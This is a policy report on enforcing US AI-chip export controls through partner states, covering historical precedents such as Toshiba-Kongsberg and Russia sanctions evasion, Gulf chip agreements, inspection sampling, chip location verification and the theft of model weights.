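Seizing the servers before they reach China hurts the smuggler even if he operates through a shell company, because his money is already in the servers. If the shipment is seized, he loses $60 million and never collects the $15 million profit. If *s* is the chance of seizure, his expected profit in millions of dollars is 15(1 − *s*) − 60*s*, which turns negative once *s* passes 20 percent. If the Chinese buyer paid in advance, the buyer takes the loss instead and will probably be less willing to pay in advance next time. But only local officers can seize goods in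 a partner state, so this works only where the government helps.

Suppose a partner government could spend $40 million on inspectors and customs staff to enforce rules against diversion, and that it risks a $2 billion penalty, such as investment lost to tighter chip licensing. The spending is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of the penalty by more than two percentage points, since 2 percent of $2 billion is $40 million. Even a severe penalty can therefore fail to give the government a reason to spend the money if enforcement would barely change the chance of being penalized.

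| How Washington decides | Chance of penalty without enforcement | Chance with enforcement | Expected saving | Worth $40 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalises every partner | 100% | 100% | $0 | No |
| Never penalises a partner | 0% | 0% | $0 | No |
| Judges mainly by how many chips leak | 30% | 29% | $20 million | No |
| Judges by what the government did | 30% | 10% | $400 million | Yes |

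A government has no financial reason to hire inspectors if it expects to be punished, or forgiven, whatever it does. Washington could also unintentionally judge a partner by how many chips leak, because leakage is easier to measure than effort. That would be a mistake, since much of the leakage depends on things the partner can't control, such as Chinese demand.

Strict enforcement can cost a partner government more than salaries. If $40 million of inspections also drove away $300 million of data-centre business, the total cost would be $340 million, and the risk of diversion would have to fall by more than 17 percentage points to justify it against a $2 billion penalty. Doubts about American resolve also raise the reduction needed. If the partner sees only a one-in-ten chance that Washington would impose the $2 billion penalty on a friend, the expected penalty is $200 million, and $40 million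 of enforcement has to remove 20 points of risk. With a $400 million penalty that the partner is sure Washington would impose, 10 points would be enough, so the smaller threat gives the partner more reason to enforce.

Comparing the cost of inspections with the investment lost to a penalty can't predict what Malaysia will do. The minister who pays for the inspectors may not be the one who loses the investment, and defying Washington can win votes. The comparison does suggest examining whether governments in past cases believed the threat and whether they could escape the penalty by acting.

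### Toshiba and Kongsberg, 1987

In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union nine-axis milling machines, which can cut curved surfaces such as propeller blades. Kongsberg, a state-owned Norwegian arms manufacturer, supplied the computerised controllers. The American government believed the Soviet navy used the machines to make its submarines quieter, and so harder to find. The sales broke the rules of CoCom, a committee through which the United States and its allies, including Japan and Norway, agreed on which goods to keep from communist countries.

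Norway admitted the violations in early 1987. Japan took until July, after several months of what the CIA's *The Toshiba Case* calls "foot-dragging". Its trade ministry had already investigated once but, according to The Christian Science Monitor, closed its inquiry after employees of Toshiba Machine destroyed documents and lied about the sale. It opened another only after an American newspaper published the story on 20 March 1987. The company lied again, and admissions came only after police seized its files and its employees' diaries.

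Congress sought to punish the companies. *The Return of Export Controls* recounts that on 1 July nine members smashed Toshiba stereos with sledgehammers on the Capitol lawn. Both houses voted for trade sanctions on the companies, but in different versions that they then had to reconcile. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that by mid-July Japan had promised to double its export-control staff from 40 to 80, improve inspections and prosecute the employees responsible. Japan also barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year. King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg case* puts the cost of that ban at more than $100 million, or 12 percent of the company's exports, and considers the damage to the parent company's reputation a bigger problem. Norway shut down Kongsberg's trading company. Both countries passed stricter export laws before the end of the year.

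In a September statement (Reagan Library, 1987), the Reagan administration opposed the bills against Toshiba and Kongsberg because "the real problem lies in the shortcomings of national export control systems", which it said allied governments had to fix. Congress penalized the firms anyway in August 1988, as part of a large trade act. The act banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years, but barred their parent companies only from federal contracts, with exceptions. An earlier Senate version would have banned imports of all Toshiba products.

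Japan and Norway both tightened their controls without being sanctioned, but this is not clear evidence that penalising firms alone works, because the threat to Toshiba was in practice also a threat to Japan. Toshiba was one of Japan's best-known exporters, and a ban on all its products would have hurt far more than one company. The Japanese government could reduce the threat by reforming, which gave the administration something to show Congress. The reforms probably helped to soften the final law, although Toshiba's lobbyists and its American customers also pressed for this.

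Both governments acted a year before the American penalties began, so the threat of penalties must have prompted the reforms. It is harder to tell whether the reforms stopped further leaks. The increase in staff measures only effort, and the Soviet Union collapsed before anyone had many years of results to examine.

The same approach might suit a server manufacturer or a state-backed cloud company that its government considers essential, but not a small trading firm in Kuala Lumpur whose collapse would matter little to the Malaysian government. Japan and Norway had also accepted the controls that their companies broke, whereas Malaysia and Singapore never agreed to keep chips from China.

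### Goods for Russia since 2022

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the EU and their allies banned exports of goods that Russia's arms industry needs. They jointly listed 50 types as high priority, including integrated circuits, bearings and machine tools. Most countries did not join the ban, and traders in some of them bought the goods in the West and sold them to Russia. These countries included Turkey, a NATO ally, and the UAE, which hosts American forces. Kyrgyzstan belongs to a customs union with Russia, so goods that have cleared customs there can move on to Russia with few further checks.

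*EU’s Export Embargoes on Russia* (Ito, 2026) compares sanctioned goods with others, and Russia with other destinations, from 2019 to 2024. It estimates that the embargoes cut the EU's direct exports of sanctioned goods to Russia by 73 percent, and of high-priority goods by 93 percent. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026) also counts goods arriving from other countries, and finds that Russia's total imports of high-priority goods fell by more than half in value. The real fall was probably smaller, because the tracker relies on other countries' reported sales, which miss some trade. China now accounts for about three-quarters of the reported total.

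*A game of cat and mouse*, from the Polish research institute OSW, finds that governments outside the sanctions coalition typically did nothing about evasion until coalition members pressured them. The Americans and the Europeans applied this pressure in different ways.

#### American pressure on banks

In December 2023 President Biden signed an order that let the Treasury cut foreign banks off from the American financial system if they handled payments for Russia's arms industry. Smugglers depend on banks, and a bank has far more to lose than a shell company. If a bank would earn $200,000 in fees on a $60 million shipment but lose $500 million of dollar business if caught, it should refuse the payment whenever it thinks the chance of detection is above one in 2,500.

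In 2023, Russia imported between $1 million and $10 million a month of electronic components, cameras and navigation equipment from India. Risinger and colleagues report that monthly imports rose to $69 million in June 2024 and $137 million in August, then dropped to $7 million by September. They attribute much of the drop to a letter that a senior Treasury official reportedly sent to India's banking association in July. Imports kept rising for a month after the letter, but orders already under way could explain that.

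Turkey's exports to Russia fell by 28.3 percent in the first half of 2024, to $4.16 billion, according to Charter 97's *Turkey Blocks Exports To Russia*. That figure covers all goods, so Turkish banks were probably refusing a good deal of lawful trade as well. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that Russian companies also had trouble settling payments through banks in the UAE and China, and turned to small banks with no American business. Like shell companies, those banks are hard to threaten because they have little to lose.

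The UAE's own response is hard to judge. It supplied about 5 percent of Russia's high-priority imports in 2023, according to an earlier estimate that Risinger and colleagues cite, but it publishes no trade figures detailed enough to show whether that share later changed.

Malaysia and Thailand, which also appear in the chip cases, show how trade may move when one route closes. Malaysia's sales to Russia of bearings, optical parts and similar goods peaked at $20 million in August 2024, then fell below $1 million a month for most of 2025. Thailand's sales of high-priority goods reached a record $32 million in February 2025, the last month for which Risinger and colleagues had figures. The two series cover different goods, and the study doesn't explain either change, so this is only a hint of displacement. If traders do move this easily, penalising Malaysia alone would mostly help Thai resellers,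 which is a reason to treat neighbouring countries together, as the November 2026 rule does.

#### The EU's measure against Kyrgyzstan

The EU started by putting companies in third countries on its sanctions lists, and its envoy, David O'Sullivan, asked those countries' governments for help. In June 2023 it also created a power to ban exports of chosen goods to a whole country, but did not use it for almost three years, according to UK Defence Journal's *EU targets Kyrgyzstan but China question remains unanswered*. Crossroads Asia's *EU Aims Sanctions ‘Anti-circumvention Tool’ at Kyrgyzstan* (2026) notes that the EU presents this power as a "last resort measure".

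The EU first used the power on 23 April 2026, against Kyrgyzstan. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/506* (2026) reports that in the first ten months of 2025, Kyrgyzstan's imports of high-priority goods from the EU were almost 800 percent higher than before the war, and its exports of them to Russia were 1,200 percent higher. Such percentages can be misleading when a small economy starts from a low base, but the regulation also states that the Kyrgyz authorities had neither adopted nor enforced adequate measures against re-export, despite repeated requests.

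The ban covers only metal machining centres and equipment that transmits voice and data, both useful for making or flying drones. Kyrgyz hospitals and shops can still buy nearly everything else. On the same day, the EU listed 28 more companies in third countries, including Turkey and the UAE, according to the European Commission's *EU adopts 20th package of sanctions against Russia* (2026).

Kyrgyzstan's foreign ministry protested on 27 April, saying it had been negotiating and had supplied the information the EU wanted (Fergana, *Kyrgyzstan accused the EU of double standards*, 2026). On 19 May the deputy prime minister, Daniyar Amangeldiev, said the government had suspended the registration of 50 companies suspected of evading sanctions. In early June the president appointed the economy minister as special representative for sanctions, and the minister announced that the government was liquidating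 the 50 companies at the request of "Western partners" (Kabar, *Kyrgyzstan undertakes liquidation of 50 legal entities*, 2026). The EU held a one-day training in Bishkek for Kyrgyz companies, banks and logistics firms (Bland, *EU Sanctions Seminar in Bishkek Puts Kyrgyzstan’s Russia Trade Under Scrutiny*, 2026).

The ban may not have been the main reason Kyrgyzstan shut the companies, although the order of events suggests that it worked. Amangeldiev said that the United States and Britain had supplied the allegations (RFE/RL, *Kyrgyzstan Shuts 50 Companies In New Crackdown On Russia-Related Sanctions Evasion*). The government had not named the companies, and their owners may be able to register new ones. The EU evidently wanted more, because in July it listed three more Kyrgyz companies and a Kyrgyz bank (Ismailov 2026, *EU Sanctions Kazakhstan Kyrgyzstan Firms in Latest Russia Package*).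 In November the European Commission proposed a further package with measures against third countries that help Russia (Xinhua 2026, *European Commission proposes 22nd round of sanctions against Russia*). If all 27 member states agree, the package would forbid European companies to deal with Kyrgyz cryptocurrency businesses (BlackSeaNews, *ЄС готує «удар» по схемі обходу Росією санкцій через Киргизстан*).

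The trade figures so far are inconclusive. Kyrgyz imports from Europe fell 12.6 percent in the 2026 figures published in October, according to *Главными торговыми партнерами Кыргызстана остались Россия и Китай* (2026) in the Russian government newspaper Российская газета. But Kyrgyz trade with Russia rose more than 30 percent, according to Lenta.ru's *Россия нарастила торговлю с постсоветской страной* (2026). Both figures cover all goods and include months before the ban.

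The EU used its strictest measure, the country-wide tool, against one of the weakest countries involved. China supplies far more to Russia, but the EU has listed Chinese companies without applying the tool to China itself. A powerful partner may conclude that it is unlikely to face country-wide penalties.

#### Goods that never reach the transit country

Penalising a transit state makes sense only if the goods pass through it. Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2024) studied the unusual rise in EU and British exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan in 2022 and 2023. About half of these extra exports never appeared in the import records of the country named on the paperwork. Their route ran through Russia, where they apparently stayed.

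No Kyrgyz inspector could have stopped those goods, so penalizing Kyrgyzstan for losing them would resemble the penalty in the table that applies regardless of what the government does. The EU can stop such shipments itself by checking its exporters and banning transit through Russia, a ban it has applied to a growing list of products.

These goods that disappear in Russia may also explain why Ito found only limited evidence of re-export. Ito looked for countries that bought a product from the EU and sold the same product to Russia, but the missing goods leave no record of a second sale. Ito found clearer signs that China, India and Turkey had increased their own sales of comparable products.

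AI chips can also be diverted before they reach the country named on the paperwork, as in the Gatekeeper case, so Washington should confirm that missing chips arrived in a partner state before blaming it. Chips are harder to replace than most goods on the Russian list. China can replace a German bearing for Russia more easily than anyone can replace Nvidia's best processors for China. Closing a route should therefore limit supply more for chips than for those goods.

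### How far the Khan case fits

The middlemen in A. Q. Khan's nuclear smuggling network worked in Dubai and Malaysia, which are still busy trading hubs. Governments can still easily deny involvement when private traders do the smuggling. The United States also still needs its partners for other purposes. In 2004 it wanted Pakistan's help against al-Qaeda, and today it wants Singapore to keep hosting American warships.

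A valued ally has reason to doubt that any threatened penalty will be imposed, and Pakistan had more reason than most. Reagan waived the Solarz amendment's penalty in 1988, and Pakistan's alliance with the United States grew closer after Khan's confession. A government that expects the same outcome has no financial reason to spend money on enforcement. Sparing a state doesn't rule out reform, since Pakistan passed an export law in 2004. But embarrassment and the new UN obligation may have contributed more to that law than any US action against the individuals, whom Washington sanctioned more than four years later.

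The comparison is weakest on who did the selling. Khan ran a state laboratory, while nearly all the defendants in the chip cases are private traders or company employees. Washington therefore spared the government most closely tied to the seller. If that decision was acceptable, sparing Malaysia for what a private reseller did should be easier to accept, but even if it was a mistake, it doesn't follow that Malaysia deserves punishment.

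Nvidia servers also have thousands of legitimate buyers, while centrifuge rotors have very few. A country that loses access to rotors therefore loses little, but restricting a whole country's access to servers hurts most of its legitimate buyers. The United States controls the supply of these chips, however, so when a partner's nationals divert them, it can refuse to sell that partner the next shipment. This penalty is more suitable than the ones it had against Pakistan in 2004, when it could have withheld aid and weapons but was providing them for the war in Afghanistan.

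Partners also feel less obliged to help, because AI chips have no equivalent of UN Security Council Resolution 1540. Many Asian governments see the controls as US policy in a rivalry with China, and both countries are among their largest trading partners. Appeals to duty will have little effect, so Washington has to rely more on what a partner stands to gain or lose.

Delay matters more with chips than with centrifuges because chips lose value faster. Khan took his first centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s, and Libya still wanted that technology around 2000. Nvidia's H100 went on sale in 2022, and by 2025 the company was selling the much faster B300. If Washington waited almost five years to act, as it did over Khan, the sanctions would concern chips that the best Chinese laboratories no longer wanted for their largest models, though China would still have use for them. Stopping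 the next shipment is therefore more important than punishing the last one. Washington also has repeated opportunities to influence a partner, because the partner will soon want newer chips.

Khan's network depended on a few people with rare knowledge and contacts. After its exposure, their arrests and Libya's disclosures shut it down, years before the American sanctions. Many chip brokers are much easier to replace, so penalties on individuals will probably be less effective for chips than this precedent suggests.

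### Sparing the state, punishing it or escalating

The best reason not to penalise a partner government is that investigators need its help. A government may decide not to look for diverted chips if it expects a restriction anyway, like the one that followed Indonesia's raid on Megaspeed's subsidiary. Norway's early admission in 1987 and Singapore's help with the Megaspeed inquiry show that a government can cooperate when nobody has penalised it.

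Better relations with a partner state can also reduce re-exports. Re-exports to Russia through Armenia almost stopped in 2025, and Caspian Post's *How Russia Uses the South Caucasus to Circumvent Sanctions* attributes this mainly to Armenia's improving ties with the United States. This is one outlet's explanation, but a government could plausibly give up a profitable trade for a more valuable relationship.

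However, OSW found that governments outside the sanctions coalition usually acted only under pressure. The UAE in 2007 and Malaysia in 2025 also tightened their rules soon after American threats. These cases make it hard to defend a policy of never threatening the state, which would also leave Washington relying on fines that shell companies can't pay.

But most of this evidence supports *threatening* states rather than punishing them. The UAE, Japan, Malaysia and India's banks acted before any penalty on the state took effect. Kyrgyzstan is the clearest case of a government that acted after one, though why it acted is uncertain. A penalty already in force can hurt honest buyers for years without making the government act. However, partners will stop believing a threat that Washington never carries out, as Pakistan apparently did after 1988.

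Escalating penalties can keep the threat believable without making it enormous. Washington would first penalize the firms and individuals, then add a limited restriction on the state if its government failed to act, and go further only if the failure continued or evidence showed that officials were involved. An all-or-nothing penalty invites a waiver, as the Solarz amendment showed. Washington is much more likely to delay a partner's next order of chips than to cut off all its aid.

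In a chip case, the United States could first charge or list the companies and, on the same day, send the partner government a written request with serial numbers and a deadline of perhaps 30 days. If the government ignored the request, BIS could hold up licences for large new orders of the fastest chips, while small hospitals and universities kept their access. If officials knew about the diversion and let it continue, the United States could stop those sales and downgrade the country's export status. It could reserve sanctions on ministries or senior officials for a government that had directed the diversion. Good evidence of this at the outset would justify skipping the earlier steps.

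The EU's experience gives this approach some support. When it banned the two products for Kyrgyzstan in April 2026, it also removed five financial institutions in third countries from its lists because they had closed loopholes and ended the activities it objected to. Although these were businesses rather than states, they responded to a penalty they could end by changing their conduct. The Kyrgyz ban also came after listings and talks had failed, so the government could hardly say it had no warning.

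Escalation has two weaknesses. The EU took nearly three years to use its power against a country, and in that time a smuggler could move more than one generation of chips. Fixed deadlines would help, though diplomats usually extend them. A government might also do just enough at each stage to avoid the next, for example by closing 50 shell companies while their owners open 50 more. Washington can guard against that by asking for results it can check, such as a count of particular servers, instead of accepting an announcement.

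A partner state may also conclude that it will not be penalised for its first scandal, because penalties on the state come only later. BIS may therefore need to require licences for large orders from a risky country as a precaution, before it has decided whether the government is at fault.

The evidence modestly favours escalation over either alternative. No government has yet tried rapid escalation on AI chips, and the outcome of each older case had other causes whose effects cannot be fully separated. The United States has also already gone past the first step with Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Restrictions already in force can give those governments a reason to act only if acting would end them.

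## Terms on which a partner keeps or regains access

If a restriction is to end when a partner acts, the two governments need terms they can check. The United States has come closest to writing such terms with the UAE and Saudi Arabia, which it has offered advanced chips since May 2025 in return for investment and security promises. The published terms are fairly exact about who may receive the chips, but vague about what either government must do to prevent diversion.

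### The Gulf agreements

The United States and the UAE announced their technology framework in May 2025, when President Trump visited Abu Dhabi. Its main project is a data centre campus that would eventually draw 5 gigawatts of power. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025) describes a 1-gigawatt first stage built to "robust US security standards". The Commerce Department said that G42, an Emirati AI company, would build the campus and operate it with several American companies, and that the UAE would take "stringent measures to prevent diversion". G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the UAE's national security adviser, so Washington would find it hard to penalise the company without also penalising the state.

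KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China* quotes two further commitments published by the White House. The UAE would pay for American data centres at least as large and powerful as its own, and it would bring its national security regulations closer to American ones. The first commitment is easy to measure but unrelated to diversion, so the UAE could meet it in full while regularly losing chips. The second concerns diversion, but the White House did not say which regulations would change or by when.

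Reuters' sources said the UAE might import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. This is the best-known figure in the agreement, but it is unofficial, and neither the White House nor the Commerce Department mentioned a number. The official figure came six months later, on 19 November 2025, when the department authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, a Blackwell product, each, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Each company's limit is 7 percent of the reported annual figure.

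Humain's later plans help show the scale of the approvals. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) reports an expansion of up to 84 megawatts for about 27,000 chips, or roughly 3.1 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 35,000 chips would need about 110 megawatts. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (2025) gives 200 megawatts as the UAE's plan for 2026 alone, and the first gigawatt would hold more than 300,000 chips.

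The conditions on G42 and Humain are mostly secret. Commerce said the companies must meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025). BIS was still "engaging" with them about these requirements on the day of the announcement, which suggests it had not settled all the details. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) describes the approvals as a regulatory precedent. If so, other governments can learn little from it because they can't read the conditions.

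In July 2026 BIS replaced licences for some Emirati buyers with a list of approved recipients (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026). The list includes Emirati government agencies, including the defence ministry, but not state-owned corporations. It also includes eight American companies, such as Microsoft and OpenAI, and two Emirati ones, G42 and its cloud business, Core42. The rule does not limit how many chips they may receive, and it publishes no security or reporting conditions for G42, though earlier conditions may continue under a private agreement.

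The approval of G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise. By then they must become American companies or apply again, and the rule doesn't explain how an Emirati company would become American. An expiry date is useful because it lets BIS end access without accusing anyone. But BIS tied this one to the companies' nationality when it could have tied it to whether inspectors had found their chips.

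BIS also promised to "favorably review" applications involving MGX, a state-backed Emirati investment firm. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX had used a digital currency from a Trump family-affiliated company to make a $2 billion investment. Senator Elizabeth Warren condemned the decision and wanted the commerce secretary to testify about it. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, argued that the new status would strengthen AI security and called some of the commentary inaccurate (Combs 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). His company benefits from the rule, so his assurance is weak evidence, and publishing the conditions would answer Warren better. If they remain unpublished, Indonesian officials may conclude that investment and connections matter more to the US government than raids on smugglers.

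The July rule doesn't cover Saudi Arabia, where Humain, a company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, still needs licences. Its October 2026 expansion with Nvidia would add up to 84 megawatts, of which 50 are for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). The first chips were due to start operating in the last quarter of 2026, and the rest in 2027. TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that Humain was already serving customers in August with chips from AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor.

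These announcements give plans and capacity, so they are a poor guide to how many chips have arrived. Microsoft gave one of the few delivery figures in November 2025, when it said it had brought the equivalent of 21,500 A100s to the UAE and had licences for the equivalent of 60,400 more.

### What partners have changed themselves

Malaysia has made the clearest legal change. Since 14 July 2025, anyone sending American AI chips out of the country, or through it, has had to notify the authorities at least 30 days ahead and get a permit. The rule gives customs officers grounds to hold a shipment without proving where it would end up.

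But a smuggler is unlikely to apply for a permit, so the rule works only if customs officers inspect the right shipments, as they did with the 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur airport in June 2026. Customs believed a syndicate had routed those servers through Malaysia to avoid restrictions on shipping them directly, according to The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026).

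Malaysia's permit covers chips only when they leave the country. Teoh reports that importing them requires no licence. A company can therefore import 1,000 servers and, without a permit, sell half of them to another Malaysian company or rent all of them to a customer in Shanghai, although American rules now restrict such rentals. Malaysia's current review of re-exports would be much easier if officials had recorded serial numbers when the chips arrived.

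Singapore has relied on existing laws and has not published the terms of the enforcement arrangement it is discussing with Washington. Thailand has promised closer scrutiny but has not yet made it a legal duty. The UAE replaced its 2007 export law in 2021, but the evidence of more recent reform is mainly American praise. When BIS relaxed the rules in July, it called the country "a regional leader" in export control but cited no Emirati law passed since the 2025 agreement.

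### Inspectors and samples

BIS has too few people abroad to check many buyers in person. In 2025 CNAS found that a single American export control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia. If that officer visited three sites a week, the total would be about 150 a year, including buyers of machine tools and aircraft parts as well as chips. The UAE is better covered because BIS keeps an officer there.

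Inspectors can check a random sample, however, rather than every server. If a share *f* of the servers is missing, the chance that a sample of *n* includes none of them is about (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With a tenth missing, a sample of 30 has a 96 percent chance of revealing a gap. If only 1 percent are missing, inspectors need a sample of about 300 for a 95 percent chance. With more than a third missing, as Nvidia's auditors first found at Megaspeed, a sample of ten would almost certainly reveal it.

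Sampling works only if the inspectors draw the sample themselves from a complete list of serial numbers. They also have to visit the company's other data halls on the same day, or staff could move servers between halls before they arrive. A missing server may be out for repair or turn up later, as Nvidia says Megaspeed's chips did, so it should prompt an inquiry rather than be treated as proof of diversion.

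Some evidence, such as electricity bills, can be checked without an American inspector. An eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so a hall with 1,000 of them in heavy use should have a correspondingly large bill. In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security created an authorisation that would let data centres vetted in advance receive chips without a new licence each time. That approach suits large operators better than small resellers, who may not keep the servers.

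### Knowing the customers

Even a complete count of servers doesn't show who is using them, so officials also need the operator's customer records. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the November 2026 rule requires data centres to investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers. This is difficult when a customer rents through a reseller or its owner hides behind a nominee. A Malaysian law requiring disclosure would help, because Malaysian officials could demand bank records or company registers that an American agency can't reach.

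Nvidia can also refuse customers it doesn't trust. Zawya's *Nvidia halves Asia buyer list in China chip crackdown, FT reports* describes the cut and closer checks on buyers in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan. A supplier can act in days, without proof that would satisfy a court. But an honest buyer may not learn why Nvidia dropped it, and a partner government can't negotiate its companies back onto a private list.

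### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

A chip can help prove its location by replying to a trusted computer at a known place, say Kuala Lumpur. The computer sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends back. The signature shows which chip replied, and the delay sets a maximum distance between the chip and the computer.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The message has to go both ways, so each millisecond of delay allows for at most 100 kilometres of distance, or 150 if the signal travels by radio at the speed of light. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a chip's reply in 8 milliseconds, the chip is within 800 kilometres by fibre, or 1,200 by radio. It can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,500 kilometres away.

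A slow reply proves much less, because after 30 milliseconds the chip could be in Shenzhen or in Malaysia on a congested network. Added delay can make a chip seem farther away but not nearer, so the method is good at confirming that a chip is where its owner says it is. It fails if an attacker extracts the secret key and uses it in another machine. A chip gives no reply if its owner disconnects it or if a compliant data centre loses its connection, so officials would have to visit to find out which happened. The check also can't detect a Chinese customer who rents the chip remotely.

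Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require checks on exported chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that in November 2026 lawmakers were considering adding the act and two other chip-security bills to the annual defence bill, whose final text they expected to release in December.

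The bill is less strict than its name suggests. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), a blog post by a writer who claims no legal expertise, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. Commerce would have up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on chips going abroad, and could choose either signals from the chip or "periodic on-site audits." Rehman argues that inspectors should arrive at random or on very short notice, because a company expecting a periodic audit can tidy up before it. The dummy servers in the Supermicro case support this objection. The requirement would apply when a chip is exported, re-exported or transferred, so it appears not to cover chips already installed abroad unless they move again.

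The Semiconductor Industry Association, Nvidia's trade group, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them but never put this in writing. Foster has an interest in that account, and Nvidia has not confirmed it. Still, the timing method relies on simple physics and ordinary cryptography. The harder engineering problems are protecting the keys and running the system reliably on millions of chips, and a trial in one partner country would reveal more about these problems than further correspondence would.

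### Sovereignty and commercial secrecy

A partner may object to foreign officials searching its companies, especially to enforce a rule it never adopted. Washington can address much of this objection by letting local officers lead. The partner's inspectors would enter under their own law, and American engineers would accompany them to read serial numbers, much as BIS agents worked alongside Singaporean officers in June 2025. This arrangement is compatible with Malaysia's insistence on a review under domestic law.

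A country that wants the best AI hardware has few alternatives to American chips, so it is not very persuasive for Washington to point out that nobody has to buy them. It would be fairer to give the partner something in return, such as faster licences and equal treatment with American companies operating on its territory.

Location checks also raise the worry that a chip responding to a foreign company's messages might accept a shutdown command. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and remote shutdown features, and Nvidia denied that its chips had any. A location check doesn't require a shutdown function, and the partner's own engineers could examine the software to confirm there isn't one. But the partner would also have to trust later updates, so a cautious government might reasonably prefer physical inspections.

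Data-centre operators worry that a list of their customers and the capacity each one rents could reach the American cloud companies that compete with them, which are close to the US government. Inspectors don't need to see customers' data or models, or what they pay. The partner's regulator could hold the customer list and tell BIS only about customers with a Chinese owner or an owner it can't identify. American law already limits what BIS may disclose from licence applications, and an agreement could apply similar limits to inspection records, though some risk of leaks would remain.

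### A workable agreement

An agreement with a country like Malaysia could be short. The periods below are illustrative.

| Term | What the governments agree | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Duties | The partner registers advanced AI chips by serial number, records each sale and answers American requests for inspection | Owners leave chips off the register |
| Deadline | The register is complete within 90 days, and each request gets an answer within 30 | Officials obtain one extension after another |
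| Inspector | A joint team with a legal right of entry tests random servers on a day's notice | Someone warns the owner |
| Relief | BIS speeds up small orders after 90 days, exempts inspected operators after nine months and lifts the country requirement after 18 | Operators wait for relief and then divert |
| Withdrawal | An operator that can't explain missing servers within 30 days gets no more; the whole country loses relief only if its government obstructs inspectors | Washington overlooks obstruction by a useful ally |

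Officials can check the register against records that the owners don't control, chiefly the manufacturers' sales records and the partner's import data. Chips smuggled in under false descriptions may still go undetected, so customs officers would have to keep physically inspecting shipments. To make extensions harder to obtain, the agreement could postpone the relief by one day for each day that the register is late.

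The joint team should choose its sites by lot on the morning of the visit, so that few people can leak the choice. If the governments hire a private auditor, they should pay it from a common fund, because an auditor paid by the data centre has a reason to be lenient. Random inspections should continue after the country requirement ends. Otherwise an operator could behave well for 18 months and then sell all its chips, perhaps just as a newer generation makes them due for replacement.

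A government might also prosecute for show, charging a few drivers and warehouse clerks and announcing the arrests while leaving the financiers alone. Washington would encourage this if it counted arrests, so it should instead give credit for servers that inspectors locate, money that courts freeze and records that help identify the buyer. It should not demand convictions, because a government can promise them only if its courts aren't independent, and verdicts from such courts would have little value.

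The withdrawal term is most likely to fail when the partner matters to Washington for other reasons, as Pakistan did. Limiting the automatic penalty to one operator makes it easier to impose. For obstruction by the government itself, the agreement could require BIS to publish a finding within 60 days and either withdraw relief or explain why not. An administration could still excuse an ally, but it would have to do so publicly.

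The partner fears that Washington will keep the restriction even if the partner meets every term. American officials may find new reasons for delay, and no official wants to be blamed if chips go missing after the restriction ends. BIS could reduce this fear by having the licence requirement end after 18 months unless it publishes evidence that the partner has missed a particular term. BIS has already used a similar default for G42, whose access ends on a fixed date unless BIS acts.

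A future administration could reimpose the requirement the next day, and a partner would have little legal recourse. The agreement should therefore also give Washington something to lose. If relief came more than 60 days late without a published reason, the partner could suspend American participation in the inspections, and BIS would again have to rely on one officer and whatever the companies chose to show it.

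## Responding when model weights leak

Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inspector can't detect the theft by looking for something missing, as they could with a server. The copy also crosses borders without passing through customs. A government can't undo the loss after a leak, but it can try to deter the next one and limit what the thief does with the copy.

As of early December 2026, there is no public record of a leading American model's weights leaking through a partner state. This is less reassuring than it would be for chips, because the owner would see few signs of a thief running a stolen model in private. The known cases involve other kinds of secrets or less advanced models, so they are only a partial guide to what Washington would face.

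### How quickly a model can leave

The size of a weights file is the number of weights multiplied by the storage each one needs. American developers rarely publish the number of weights in their best models, but Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion. At one byte each, they take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive smaller than a phone. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so sending it over a 100-megabit office connection takes about 22 hours. Over a 10-gigabit link, which is common in data centres, it takes 13 minutes.

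Chip diversion is slower than theft of model weights. The 917 servers in the Aperia case allegedly changed hands over about nine months, so stopping the sales halfway could have prevented the transfer of many of them. A thief needs to copy a model's weights only once, and will probably have finished before anyone starts to investigate.

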